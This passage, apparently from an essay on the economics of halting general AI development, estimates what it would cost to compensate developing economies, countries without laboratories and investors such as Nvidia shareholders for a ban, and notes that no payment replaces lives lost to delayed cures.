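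Larger developing economies are much harder to compensate. If general AI would have added half a percentage point to annual growth beyond what other AI can supply, $70 billion a year would fall short in the second year of the halt, and $310 billion a year would fall short in the sixth. If it would have added a full point, no plausible budget would come close to covering the losses. But if AI's effect on growth is as small as Acemoglu thinks, existing AI would deliver nearly all of it, leaving almost nothing to compensate.

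Governments could also afford to pay most countries without laboratories for their consent, and to cover the costs that a laboratory can document. They could not afford to compensate investors fully. If a ban halved Nvidia's value of $4 trillion, compensating its shareholders alone would cost $2 trillion, as much as thirteen years of aid at the 2026 level.

If general AI would have made growth explosive everywhere, even the richest donors could not cover the losses, because they would have lost the same growth. They could instead offer a larger share of a smaller world economy.

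No sum can replace the years lost by people who die before a cure arrives. A larger fund could reduce the number of these deaths only by paying for narrow research that finds the same cures sooner.
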